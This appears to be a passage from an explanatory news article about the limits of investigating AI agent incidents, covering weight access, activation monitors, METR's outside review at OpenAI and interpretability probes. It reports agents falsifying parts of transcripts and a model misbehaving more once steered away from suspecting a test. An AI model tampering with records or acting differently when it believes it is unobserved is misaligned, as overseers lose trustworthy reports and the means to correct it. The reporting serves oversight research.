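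If a model's weights are public, anyone who runs it can install a monitor, as Alfano and colleagues did with two open-source serving programs. They can also leave the monitor out, and the developer can't tell. Even with the weights, looking inside a large model can be difficult. Henry notes that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes serious computing power to examine. A customer who rents an open model from a hosting company still depends on what the host chooses to install.

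Outside investigators face the same barrier, which limited what they could find out after the Hugging Face breach. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Henry, their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. They couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI had locked away the model's weights as part of its response to the breach. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it also kept anyone from testing it.

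The transcripts were not a fully reliable record. Henry quotes METR's finding that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. METR also said it might have missed better attempts. But OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. METR and OpenAI may have examined different records. If an investigator later gets the weights and recalculates the activations from a falsified transcript, the result will be the activations of a run that never took place. A monitor avoids this problem if it stores its scores while the agent works, in a place the agent can't write to.

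Henry, who develops probes and so has a stake in the answer, found no mention of activations or interpretability in either METR's report or OpenAI's. He concludes that nobody is known to have read the model's internals during the incident or afterwards. He concedes that the tools may not have been ready for such long and complicated runs. He also concedes that his own probes detect concepts rather than intentions, and that he hasn't shown they work against agents that know about them.

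He also gives an example of what access to the weights can add. In Anthropic's tests before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, and an evaluator who could only send it text would have recorded that rate of zero. When researchers steered the model away from suspecting a test, it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of the scenarios, though usually in no more than 5%. Steering in random directions had no such effect.

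The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR also recommends retraining the model with parts of the data removed to see whether the behaviour disappears. Both methods would help explain why a model misbehaved, but they depend on the developer's cooperation.

Lawmakers have also started to ask for evidence of this kind. In its letter, Rep. Casar's office recalls an earlier question to Anthropic about evidence other than transcripts. In one incident, the model correctly reasoned that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then concluded that they were simulated. Its written reasoning is not enough to establish whether it believed this. Anthropic says it is rerunning the models in altered environments and inspecting their internal states to find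 out. So far, only Anthropic can carry out that inspection or check the result.
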